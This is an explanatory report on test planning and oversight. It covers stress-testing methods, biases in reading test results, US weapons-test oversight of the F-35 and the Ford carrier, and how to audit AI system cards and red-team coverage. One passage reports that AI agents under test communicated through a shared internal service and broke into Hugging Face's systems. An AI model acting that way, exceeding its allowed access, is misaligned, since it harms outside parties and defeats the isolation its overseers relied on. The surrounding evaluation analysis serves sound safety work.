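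This worked because the failures were concentrated. In one problem, 82 per cent of one model's errors involved the fraction 2/7. Most of the reductions in the number of trials were more than twofold, and the largest was 156-fold, but in some cases there was no reduction. The models also answered each question several times and took a majority vote, which removes random errors and leaves the systematic ones that the method can learn. The method would probably help less with an assistant that answers only once, or one whose failures are scattered.

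Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way an accident could happen. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. A learning program controls the disturbances in a simulator at each moment. It receives a reward if the aircraft nearly collide and a penalty based on the distance between them if they do not. The logarithm of each disturbance's probability is also added to its reward. This number is negative, and less likely disturbances lower the reward more. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so maximizing the total reward steers the program toward the most probable route to an accident.

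For the medication assistant, a slow database (probability 0.1), an interrupted pharmacist (0.2) and an edit by a second agent (0.05) might together cause an overdose. If these events are independent, this route to an overdose has a probability of 0.001. A route that needs three services to break down independently, each with a probability of 0.01, would be 1,000 times less likely, so the search would favour the first. Lee and colleagues also searched for situations in which ACAS X failed but the older collision-avoidance system did not. After an update, the hospital could similarly search for situations in which the new version of the assistant fails but the old one did not.

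The search produces an example of an accident but doesn't estimate how likely one is, and the example is only as realistic as the simulator. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) warns that such searches tend to settle on a single failure. After fixing it, the team has to search again.

### Mistakes in reading the results

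Unequal sampling makes a simple failure count misleading. In the Neyman plan, the team will see about 15 failures in 200 trials, or 7 per cent, although the assistant fails only 1 per cent of the time in use. Weighting each stratum's failure rate by its share of use corrects this.

Choosing trials as results arrive creates a second error, in the opposite direction. Suppose a scenario fails half the time, and the team runs it again only if the first run fails. Half of such tests will stop after one pass and record a failure rate of zero. A quarter will record two failures, or 100 per cent, and a quarter will record a failure and a pass, or 50 per cent. The average recorded rate is 37.5 per cent, below the true 50. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains that this happens more generally because the method stops testing a scenario whose early results are low by chance,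 leaving the error in place, but runs more trials when early results are high, which corrects the error.

Testers can reduce this bias by weighting each result by the inverse of the method's probability of choosing that test, but *Online Multi-Armed Bandits with Adaptive Inference* (2021) notes that this makes the estimate much more variable. A safer approach is to use the adaptive search to find failures and a separate random sample to estimate how often they occur.

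Thompson sampling also chooses only from the scenarios on its list, so it cannot find a hazard that the team left off. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that even a listed scenario is "unexamined" rather than safe if it lacks trials.

When testers stop a run to save money, its result is unknown. If they stop 20 of 100 runs and four of the other 80 fail, the failure rate among all 100 could be anywhere from 4 to 24 per cent. Counting the stopped runs as passes gives the lowest figure. Ignoring them gives 5 per cent, which may be too low because long, expensive runs may well be the difficult ones. In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) study the related problem of predicting how many steps an agent will need to finish a task. They show that treating every stopped run as an error makes predictions too cautious, while ignoring the missing errors makes them too optimistic.

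Their remedy is to continue a random sample of the stopped runs and weight the results. If the hospital finishes five of its 20 stopped runs and two fail, each finished run represents four stopped ones, so the estimate is 4 + 2 × 4 = 12 failures in 100. Five runs give only a rough answer, but that is better than assuming an answer. If nurses would face the same time limit in real use, however, a run that exceeds it has failed.

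### How budget cuts can delay the detection of new risks

Budget cuts can also distort tests that track AI systems over several years. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated tests meant to warn when AI models become able to do a dangerous kind of task. He measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Based on data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, he assumed that the length of task models could handle would double about every seven months. In the same data, doubling the length of a task roughly doubled the cost of testing a model on it.

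A full evaluation in the simulation includes tasks that a model completes anywhere from 90 per cent to 10 per cent of the time. When money is short, the evaluators drop the hardest tasks first. If five levels of difficulty cost 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, dropping the hardest level saves more than half the money.

Bova compared two ways of detecting when a model can do tasks that take a person about two weeks. One adds up the model's success rates, giving harder tasks more weight, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a fixed score. With a reduced budget, this alarm came late or not at all. For example, if the five levels have weights of 1 to 5, leaving out the top level lowers the maximum score from 15 to 10, so an alarm set at 11 can never sound, however capable the model becomes.

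The other method fits an S-shaped curve to success at different difficulties and uses it to estimate the length of task that the model completes half the time. It caused no delay in the simulations, even with large cuts, because success on easier tasks helped to locate the curve. But the method was bound to do well, because Bova generated the simulated results from the same kind of curve and gave every model the same slope, although the slopes in the real data varied considerably. If a real model did well on easy tasks and better or worse than expected on hard ones, evaluators who had dropped the hard tasks would not find out. They should keep at least a few of the hardest tasks and cut repeated trials of easy ones.

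### An example of a divided budget

Suppose the hospital has $60,000, about enough to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 requests. It decides that learning more about different kinds of failure would be more useful than establishing that one figure. An automated trial costs $2, and an hour of a pharmacist's, nurse's or outside tester's time costs $100. These figures are invented.

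| Purpose | Money | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Known hazards | $24,000 | 598 trials of each of 20 severe hazards |
| Combinations | $9,000 | 10 trials of each of the 432 combinations |
| Open-ended search | $18,000 | 180 hours of people trying to make the assistant fail |
| Retesting after repairs | $9,000 | about 4,500 trials |

Known hazards get the largest share because the team already has reason to believe they could kill a patient. For each hazard, 598 trials with no failures would support a claim that the assistant fails less than once in 200 times when that hazard arises. Dividing the share equally among these hazards is also a judgement. If one worries the pharmacists more than the rest, the hospital could spend about $6,000 on 2,995 trials of it and support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000, but it would have to test four of the others less or not at all.

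The combinations get a small share because each automated trial uses little of the budget and the table has only 432 rows. Ten trials will almost certainly expose a combination that fails 40 per cent of the time, but will miss one that fails 2 per cent of the time about four times in five. The hospital accepts that because it expects interactions to cause large, obvious failures. If it had listed 20 factors, it would have to use a covering array.

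The open-ended search is the hardest part of the budget to justify, because nobody can calculate the value of finding a hazard that is not on the list. The hospital spends 30 per cent on it because the assistant is new and has no incident record. For a small update to a product with years of incident reports, 10 per cent might be enough. The team should review the search after 90 hours. If testers are still finding new kinds of serious failure, the search should continue, and the hospital should consider delaying the release. If the last 40 hours have produced only variations of known faults, the remaining money could go to testing the known hazards.

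The amount to reserve for retesting depends on how many faults the hospital expects to repair, and $9,000 would cover new trials for only seven of the 20 hazards. A supplier with a poor record would justify a larger reserve. Without enough money for retesting, the hospital would have to release repaired software with test results from the version before the repair.

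## Judging test adequacy in US weapons programmes

After a team has spent its test budget, someone has to decide whether the tests were enough to support its conclusions. The team is badly placed to judge this because it chose the tests and usually wants to release the system. In 1983, Congress gave this job for major US weapons to the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E).

### What DOT&E does

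DOT&E approves the military services' plans for operational tests, observes important tests, and reports the results to Congress and the Secretary of Defense. It also oversees live-fire testing, which examines how well a system withstands attack and how much damage its own weapons do.

Each report judges the testing separately from the weapon. Testing is adequate if it is enough to support the conclusions. For the weapon, the report assesses whether it is effective (able to carry out its missions), suitable (reliable, safe and practical to use), survivable and lethal. If the medication assistant gave many wrong doses in a thorough trial, the testing would be adequate and the assistant ineffective. Testing it only on 2,000 short requests in English would be inadequate even if it passed them all, because nobody would know how it performs in Arabic.

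According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office checks that a test plan provides six things:

1. enough data for a credible judgement of effectiveness and suitability;
2. coverage of the operating conditions and threats, with users carrying out realistic missions;
3. evidence that any simulations are accurate enough for their purpose;
4. a complete assessment of survivability and lethality, including threats such as cyber attack as well as physical weapons;
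5. test equipment that represents the production version;
6. enough money and other resources to run the tests.

The fiscal year 2025 ran from October 2024 to September 2025. During it, DOT&E approved 87 test plans and 28 broader test strategies, and rejected one of each because the programme lacked the resources to check its simulations. That is an approval rate of 98 per cent, but it doesn't mean that 98 per cent of the plans were complete, because DOT&E commonly attached conditions. These concerned:

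- capabilities that the plan did not test;
- too few resources or test events;
- weak plans for checking simulations;
- survivability plans that left out connected systems or non-physical threats;
- missing environments, including arctic and tropical ones.

DOT&E found these coverage gaps on paper, when they were still cheap to fix. The office also promotes designed experiments as a way to learn more from a few trials.

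### Results for 2025

| Judgement | Systems judged | Yes | Partly | No | "Yes" in the previous nine years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the testing adequate? | 26 | 16 (62%) | 6 | 4 | similar share |
| Was the system effective? | 11 | 4 (36%) | 4 | 3 | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Was it suitable? | 13 | 3 (23%) | 2 | 8 | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Was it survivable? | 12 | 6 (50%) | 2 | 4 | 40 of 132 (30%) |

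DOT&E gives several reasons why testing fell short in ten of the 26 evaluations. Some systems went to troops early, without operational testing. In other cases, the tested system differed from the one that troops received, testers did not carry out the test plan properly, simulations were inadequate, or there was too little data for rigorous analysis. Some test ranges could not provide realistic conditions, and some instruments could not record them.

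The office also lists limitations discovered during or after testing. Cyber testers were not allowed to test some networks and subsystems, although an enemy would not respect that restriction. Safety rules prevented some tests, and some computer models left out ways a weapon could damage the system.

DOT&E published 28 reports on individual systems. In ten of them, it had too little data to fully assess effectiveness, suitability or survivability. In eight, it had not planned to judge one or more of these, because an earlier report had done so or because the question was outside the report's scope. The table therefore has only 11 judgements on effectiveness.

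With only 11 judgements in a year, four or fewer systems would be effective about one time in five, even if each still had a 53 per cent chance of being effective. The drop in suitability is harder to attribute to chance, since three or fewer suitable systems out of 13 would occur about 6 per cent of the time at the earlier rate. But there is a fair chance of finding one unusual result among three comparisons, and survivability rose.

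Selection is a bigger problem for the effectiveness figure than chance. A system is counted only after testers have collected enough data to judge it, so programmes with long test delays are left out. DOT&E had too little evidence to judge either the latest F-35 software or the Navy's newest aircraft carrier. The figure is therefore not the share of all US weapons that work. Over the previous nine years DOT&E judged the effectiveness of about 19 systems a year, so a total of 11 is low. This could reflect the timing of programmes, missing data or the loss of staff during the year.

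### The F-35: waiting for software that works

The F-35 is a fighter with three versions, one each for the US Air Force, Marine Corps and Navy. It completed its initial operational testing in 2023, but the programme keeps adding capabilities, and each upgrade needs new tests. In 2025 the developers were working on two lines of software, one for aircraft with the older computers and one for those with new computers.

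The software for the F-35's older computers, 30R08, was supposed to take three test versions and reach squadrons in March 2023. By September 2025 it had gone through at least 13 versions and squadrons still did not have it, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*. The operational testers had halted testing in February 2024 because of critical faults and instability, and allowed limited testing again that October. They spent most of fiscal 2025 testing interim versions for the developers. They reported 17 deficiencies, six of them in the most severe category. Many of the 17 affected functions that had worked in earlier software.

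Those flights helped the developers but did not show how the aircraft would fight and survive on a full mission. Testing for that purpose began only in September 2025, the last month of the fiscal year, so DOT&E could not judge whether 30R08 was effective.

The newer line was further behind. By the end of September 2025 the manufacturer had delivered 158 F-35s with the new computers, but none of them was a combat-capable aircraft for the US services. The programme office considered the first two software versions unsuitable for operational testing, so testers were waiting for the third. Limited funding will also make it difficult to test weapons adequately with that version.

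Unstable software was the immediate obstacle, and a larger test budget would not have removed it. Other gaps had more to do with money and staff. Most missions in the test plan need eight fully equipped aircraft, but some are always out of service, so the programme has to plan and pay for 12. Delays in funding and contracts have made that hard. Testers ran only three of nine planned cyber tests, mainly because the cyber team had lost many staff, though the programme's funding priorities also limited opportunities to test. The aircraft available to them were permanently grounded and also needed for software development, so they could not try attacks that might disrupt the aircraft.

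Simulation was another bottleneck. Open-air ranges cannot provide threats as dense as those the F-35 would meet in a major war. DOT&E says that the Joint Simulation Environment, in which pilots fly simulated missions against such threats, made adequate initial testing possible. Each new release needs a matching model of the aircraft in the simulator. The programme does not expect the model for 30R08 to be formally accepted as accurate enough until early fiscal 2027. DOT&E considers it unacceptable that, after a further model due in 2026, the programme had contracted for only one more.

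F-35 pilots sometimes have to restart the aircraft's mission systems in flight, which could have severe consequences in combat. The maintenance software does not log these restarts automatically, and pilots have tended to underreport them. The official reliability figures therefore leave out many of these failures, and more flying would not fix this without a change in how the aircraft records them.

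### The Gerald R. Ford: waiting for a free ship

The USS Gerald R. Ford is the first of a new class of nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. The Navy received it in 2017, started operational testing in September 2022 and sent it on its first deployment in May 2023, earlier than the test plan scheduled. Testing should finish in fiscal 2027, which DOT&E says is three years later than it reported in 2022. The table, based on DOT&E's *CVN 78 Gerald R. Ford-Class Nuclear Aircraft Carrier*, shows what happened to five parts of the programme.

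| Test | Position at the end of fiscal 2025 | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Four days of flying at the required sustained rate | not run, planned for 2026 | repairs to launch and landing equipment; the ship's other duties |
| Simulation of the flying rate | not yet validated | trouble moving the model to faster computers; no data from the live test |
| Firing missiles at stand-ins for anti-ship missiles | not run, no new date | unplanned maintenance |
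| Cyber test at sea | not agreed | the Navy thinks it has enough data, and DOT&E disagrees |
| Simulated battle damage to the whole ship | run in January 2025 | fear of harming equipment limited tests of power loss |

The number of flights a carrier can launch in a given time is one of its key performance parameters. The P-8A patrol aircraft was on course to meet measures of this kind before it could search a wide area effectively. The Ford has approached the required number of flights while pilots were qualifying to land on carriers. DOT&E does not accept this as proof, because the aircraft's configuration and the tempo of flying differed from those of the combat mission in the requirement. The crew also reported that the ship flew enough missions to meet its commanders' needs on deployment. This is good evidence about the deployment, but commanders may have needed fewer flights than the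 requirement specifies.

The missing live tests also delay the simulations. The Navy needs data from the four-day demonstration to validate its model of flight operations, and it expects the official runs to take another six to 12 months after that. The missile firings would validate the model that predicts how the ship would defend itself against the full range of anti-ship missiles, most of which testers cannot fire at a carrier. Cancelling a few live tests therefore leaves many simulated results unvalidated.

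The battle-damage trial shows how testing a whole system can reveal hidden dependencies between its parts. The Navy had owned the ship for more than seven years when it simulated the effects of four weapon hits and watched how the crew contained the damage and restored the ship. During checks before the trial, engineers discovered that some auxiliary systems depended on each other in a way nobody had known about. The trial then exposed other unknown dependencies that affected the ship's ability to carry out its missions.

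Some data are missing even though the equipment is in regular use. The Ford has a new type of arresting gear, which catches aircraft as they land. The Navy has not scored any of the gear's reliability data for operational testing since that testing began in 2022, so DOT&E could not update its reliability figures.

The Ford's availability limited its testing. No test appears to have been cancelled because of its cost, although most fixes for known faults in the combat system lack funding. *Navy considering multiple timeline options for further CVN-78 testing* (Shepherd, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the carrier's deployment schedule had delayed the flying demonstration. *Despite extended operational deployments, carrier Ford faces additional testing* (Fabey) later described the ship as being on an unusually long deployment, often in combat, with its official tests still unfinished.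 Months of combat flying can reveal a lot about launching aircraft, but they do not show how the ship would cope with a type of missile that no enemy fires at it.

Targets may become the main obstacle to testing later ships in the class. The Navy tests close-range missile defence on an unmanned ship that it expects to retire in fiscal 2029, and it has not chosen a replacement. DOT&E also says the Navy's supersonic target still needs to be able to fly the evasive manoeuvres of real anti-ship missiles.

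### The cut in oversight

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. It had to end all contractor support within seven days, Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reported.

The size of the cut depends on what is counted. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Going from 126 to 30 is a 76 per cent cut. A defence official at the time put the cut at more than 50 per cent, from a starting total of 94 civilian and military staff. GAO's breakdown by area adds up to only 89 civilian posts before the order, and its total rises from 30 to 45 by January 2026.

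The list of programmes that DOT&E oversees also shrank, from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after containing between 237 and 266 in each of the four previous years. This partly offset the staff cut. GAO's breakdown shows 62 posts in the four areas that cover air, naval, land and space warfare before the order, and 28 in January 2026. That is about four programmes per post with the old list and staffing, and six with the new. If the list had stayed at 265 programmes, there would have been more than nine for each remaining post.

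GAO reviewed the changes in June 2026. The staff who assess individual programmes said they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. The sudden end of a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure offices made it harder to oversee classified work. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

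GAO's account of the risk relies heavily on the people who took on the extra work, who have an obvious interest in getting colleagues back, but the loss of posts and the interruption in data access are facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Military Times (2026) reports that GAO confirmed no case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts. That is only mildly reassuring, because the danger is that such a fault will go undocumented.

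The Pentagon's "middle tier of acquisition", a route for developing weapons quickly, lets a service skip many of the usual steps. DOT&E staff fear that the services could use it to avoid operational and live-fire tests. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. The staff cut may not be the main reason for the low number, since these programmes fall outside the office's formal mandate.

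### The department's case

Hegseth's order cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work in the office, including functions that no law required. He estimated savings of more than $300 million a year. MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* quotes a department statement that the change would return DOT&E to its intended role as an oversight body and remove duplication. The broader argument is for speed, because delivering a weapon late can also lead to deaths. In November 2025 Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

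The point about duplication has some merit, since each service has its own testers and an office that only oversees them needs fewer people than one that repeats their analysis. But the services want their weapons approved, which is a good reason to have an independent office with enough experts to challenge them. The cut also removed the office's senior deputy directors, whose rank had given them roughly the standing of a two-star general in disputes with the services.

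The argument about speed is weaker for the two programmes above. Faulty software delayed the F-35's tests, while maintenance and other duties delayed the carrier's. GAO also found in 2015 that such oversight adds only limited cost and delay. The department could strengthen its case by publishing the analysis behind the order. In a letter, two Democratic members of Congress who oppose the cuts say the department had provided no such justification by May 2026 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

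DOT&E says it shortened the list by reviewing it against its criteria for oversight. A programme qualifies if its cost exceeds or might exceed a set amount, if Congress or the department takes a strong interest in it, or if it provides a critical capability or a significant change to a weapon. DOT&E merged some entries, removed others, and kept some programmes only for live-fire oversight. GAO found that some of the removed programmes had completed testing or been cancelled, and that DOT&E had decided others no longer needed oversight.

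The drop of 92 therefore overstates the loss of scrutiny, since merging two entries shortens the list by one without leaving any weapon unexamined. But some weapons did lose oversight. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025) reports that DOT&E no longer oversees operational testing of the Army's new rifle, the XM7. In August 2026 members of Congress were still asking how much the loss of staff had influenced the removals.

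### Why a steady adequacy rate is weak evidence

The 2025 results came too early to show any effect of the cuts on the quality of testing. DOT&E found 62 per cent of the testing it judged that year adequate, much the same as in earlier years. Supporters of the cuts could cite that figure, but the order came eight months into the fiscal year, so many of those tests must have been planned or finished before the staff left.

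The rate also covers only the programmes that DOT&E still examines. Suppose the office evaluates 30 programmes and finds adequate testing in 18, or 60 per cent. It then drops ten, six of which had adequate testing. Of the remaining 20, 12 have adequate testing, so the rate is still 60 per cent. If all ten dropped programmes then stop testing realistically, the true share falls to 12 out of 30, or 40 per cent, but the published rate stays at 60 per cent. It would also stay at 60 per cent if they tested well, because it excludes them.

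The published adequacy rate could even rise, because if an office with fewer experts overlooks flaws in a test, it will record the test as adequate. To find out whether the cuts have done harm, Congress would need a sample of the dropped programmes to be reviewed by people outside the services that run them.

### What Congress has done

Congress had not restored the posts by August 2026, but the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties. The act also calls for funding for support from outside research centres. Congress told DOT&E to report, within 60 days of the year's spending law, on how the reorganisation had affected testing. DOT&E had not submitted the report by May 2026, although GAO says the office was analysing its workforce and workload in June.

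GAO's June review made no formal recommendations but raised several questions for Congress. Lawmakers could require DOT&E to oversee rapid-acquisition programmes, give the office more say over its staffing and senior posts, and have the department build its own store of test data instead of depending on a contractor. The August letter treats the gap in the law on rapid programmes as still open.

That letter also objects to a newer restriction. By 31 July 2026 DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its public website, and readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them there. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) cites an official who said that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of US military weaknesses from the reports. This is plausible, because the reports list what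 testers could not do and which faults they found. But Congress uses the reports to decide what to fund, and without public copies, outsiders will find it much harder to check next year's adequacy rate or see which programmes it leaves out.

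## Judging the coverage of AI evaluations

DOT&E can reject the test plan for a US weapon before anyone carries it out. Outside testing of AI models depends on developers granting access, as Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, points out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Most buyers have to judge the testing from what the developer publishes, mainly in a system card, which is released with a model and describes its tests and safeguards. If the hospital's supplier wants to put a new language model in the medication assistant, the system card is the easiest place to look for gaps.

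### An audit procedure

An auditor should begin with the model's intended use, because a list copied from the system card will contain only what the developer thought of.

1. List the users, the uses and the risks that matter for them. Compare this list with the card, and note any risk that the developer excluded without giving a reason.
2. Identify the version and settings that the testers used, and whether they left the safeguards on, switched them off or tried both.
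3. Note which tools the model could use, in which languages, in how long a conversation and alongside how many other agents.
4. Find out who ran each test, who chose it, who paid for it and who could change the report.
5. Record the dates, the number of trials, any limits on access, and the cost.
6. Mark each item as reported, missing or unclear, and ask the developer about the last two.

An item is missing if the developer's description shows that nobody tested it, and unclear if the description leaves open whether anyone did. For example, Arabic is missing if the developer writes "all our prompts were in English", but unclear if the developer writes "we tried several languages". Asking the developer may be enough to settle an unclear item, but only a new test can settle a missing one.

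### A system card from August 2026

Users can choose how much GPT-5.6 models reason before answering. According to OpenAI's August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 system card, the company ran all its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings it offers and its tests of the models' abilities at the highest.

| Item | What OpenAI reports | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at the lowest reasoning settings | tests on subjects such as disallowed content and mental health | reported |
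| Abilities at maximum reasoning effort | tests meant to give an upper limit | reported |
| Safety at higher reasoning settings | all safety tests used the lowest settings | missing |
| Effect of longer reasoning on safety | no pair of settings to compare | unclear |
| Behaviour with users under 18 | dedicated tests, for the first time | reported |

Both choices of setting are reasonable. OpenAI says the lowest settings account for the vast majority of use, and a test of dangerous abilities should show the most that a model can do. But as a result, the models have no safety score at their most capable setting. Longer reasoning might help a model recognise a harmful request, or help it answer one more usefully. The hospital would probably choose a high setting for dose calculations, so the published safety results would be unrepresentative of its assistant.

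The tests for under-18s are a welcome addition, but earlier launches had no dedicated tests of this kind. An auditor who started with a list of users could have found that gap without running the model. The update refers readers to the original GPT-5.6 card for safeguards, so the auditor needs both documents and should check whether the safeguard tests in the original used the models now on offer.

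An older card shows how a developer can answer the questions about people and time. OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries, tested GPT-4o in four phases from early March to late June 2024. They used an internal tool in the first three phases and the complete iPhone app only in the fourth. Tests through the interface that other companies use to build products were still under way when OpenAI wrote the card.

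That is useful detail, but the totals leave some things unclear. An Arabic speaker may have tested in English, and an auditor cannot tell from the number of languages how many hours testers spent on each. The testers also worked on versions from different stages of training, so they spent only part of the four months on anything close to the released model. No test in 2024 could cover later updates, such as the sycophantic one of April 2025.

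System cards can also leave out what outside testers found. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, OpenAI said that assessors including METR, Apollo Research and the American and British AI safety institutes had tested its o3 model. The assessors received early checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through development) and the final launch candidates. OpenAI said it reports such findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". If a card contains no findings from outside testers, the auditor should therefore mark the result as unclear, not as a pass.

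### Risks and interactions left out of scope

Some developers do not report testing for whole categories of risk. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a review which found that fewer than half of the companies examined reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks, such as biological or cyber terrorism. Those tests also appeared to lack validity. CSET adds that hardly any developers had defined how much risk they would accept, so they could decide how much was acceptable after seeing the results. The review counted what companies reported, so some may have run tests without describing them. Practice may also have improved since the review, which dates from 2025 or earlier.

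A developer that covers every category can still miss a risk if it chooses all the tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments confirm or add evidence to claims about a model's abilities and safeguards, and protect against blind spots. Checking a claim is different from finding blind spots. Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses 99 per cent of requests for help with explosives. An evaluator who repeats the test with new requests can confirm or correct the figure, but will not discover that the model gives dangerous advice about medicines. To find blind spots, evaluators need time to explore and permission to choose their own questions. Otherwise their tests will have the same gap as the developer's, which Gaikwad calls the threat-model coverage gap.

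Testing agents one at a time misses what several can do together. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing communicated through a shared internal service, so the test was not as isolated as assumed, and they broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Auditors should ask how many agents ran at once and which services they shared, just as the hospital's engineers should add the login service and the network to their matrix of interfaces.

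### Testing with and without safeguards

A model can cause serious harm on request only if it has the necessary ability and its safeguards fail. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should therefore test each model both with and without its safeguards. Tests without safeguards measure what the model could do for someone who stole it or got round the safeguards. Tests with safeguards measure how well they hold, including against people trying to defeat them.

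The researchers demonstrated the idea on four models that are now old. They measured each model's knowledge with chemistry questions relevant to weapons but mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests a would-be attacker might make and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
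| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

Either test would have been misleading on its own. Judged only by knowledge, o1 and GPT-4o look equally dangerous, while refusals alone make o1 look much like the two less knowledgeable models, even though it would be more dangerous than they are if somebody defeated its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI could reasonably let customers use o1 on OpenAI's computers, provided that nobody could steal the model, and that GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards.

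Those conclusions depend on limits of 60 per cent for knowledge and 20 per cent for compliance, which the researchers chose only for illustration. They also had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they used mild questions in place of the test they recommend. Making a weapon takes much more than answering questions about chemistry. The comparison supports the case for two tests, but does not measure how dangerous any of the models was.

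Developers' reports varied widely at the time. For o1, OpenAI had published results both for versions that seldom refused and for versions it sold. Anthropic had published only the first kind for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google only the second kind for Gemini 1.5. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1. A reader with only one kind of result can't tell whether a model is safe because it lacks an ability or because a filter hides it. In the second case, the model may become unsafe once somebody finds a way past the filter.

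### Time, access and cost

In July 2026 several people who test AI models told Axios that they were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its limit on requests. Larger tests also needed more computing power, which made good measures of hacking ability too expensive for some testers.

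An invented example shows how such limits weaken a result. Five teams share a connection that accepts ten requests a minute, so each gets two. Running continuously for five days, one team can send 14,400 requests. If each request tested a single answer and none failed, the team could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 4,800. But an AI agent may need 200 requests to finish one task, so the team would complete only 72 tasks. If none failed, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate would be 4.1 per cent.

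| Time | Connection | Tasks completed | Upper limit if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | shared by five teams | 72 | 4.1% |
| 5 days | one for each team | 360 | 0.8% |
| 28 days | shared by five teams | 403 | 0.7% |

Giving each team its own connection would therefore help almost as much as extending the test to four weeks. But people would still need the extra time to design tasks, repair faulty ones and read the results. Teams that run short of time may drop the longest tasks first, which in Bova's simulation could delay or prevent a warning.

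The material for a test can be expensive, apart from the cost of computing. A client asked EquiStamp, a company that builds evaluations, for a harder version of a popular security test that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said he would have to buy information about these flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. A set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each flaw would lose its value for the test once its details became public. One developer suggested that its model could search the open internet for flaws instead, which would save money but expose strangers' computers to the test.

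These accounts come from a small number of people, several of them unnamed, and from a company that sells evaluations. Axios gives a price for software flaws but none for computing, so the claim of rising costs depends on what testers said. The contrast with GPT-4o's four months of red teaming is also weaker than it looks, because that period covered many unfinished versions, while the testers in 2026 were describing access shortly before release.

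Money is probably not the main limit for every evaluator. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. That money can pay for staff and computing time, but not for earlier access to a model that a developer does not want to show. Chan thinks that short testing periods, limited connections and expensive tests all follow from voluntary access, because evaluators "have to stay on their good side". An evaluator that publicly complains about having only three days to test a model may get no access to the next one.

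### What the EU Code asks for

The European Union has written down what evaluators should receive. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced models. Companies that sign it promise to assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation of people. For these assessments, the Code asks signatories to provide:

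- enough time to design, run, correct and analyse the tests, with at least 20 business days given as an example that suits most risks and methods;
- adequate access, including, where appropriate, the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- information such as the model's standing instructions, relevant training data and earlier test results;
- enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats;
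- enough staff and engineering help to find software faults or refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

The same terms apply to outside evaluators. A company must use outside evaluators unless its model is similar to one already judged safe or it cannot find anyone qualified. If it finds no one qualified, it must have started looking early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and answers without their permission. This protects the test, because a company that kept the questions could train its next model on them.

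A test lasting a few days would fall well short of the Code's example of twenty business days. But the example is not a fixed minimum, and a company could argue that a familiar automated test needs less time. The requirement for adequate computing power is also open to argument, because a shared connection that is adequate for 500 short questions might be far from adequate for 500 long tasks.

The Code also requires testers to match the tools and set-up that people are likely to use, and to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. It suggests documenting how the test environment differs from the real one, to show that results apply outside the test. Engineers who follow the "test as you fly" rule keep the same kind of record.

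The Code is of limited value to the hospital because it covers models, not the products built on them, so complying with it would not involve testing the medication assistant as a whole. Public information may also be scarce. CSET criticises the Code for requiring companies to publish summaries only when a model could pose more risk than others on the market, and then only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The full reports go to the EU's AI Office, so an outside auditor could still have to mark half the list as unclear even if a company complied fully with the Code.

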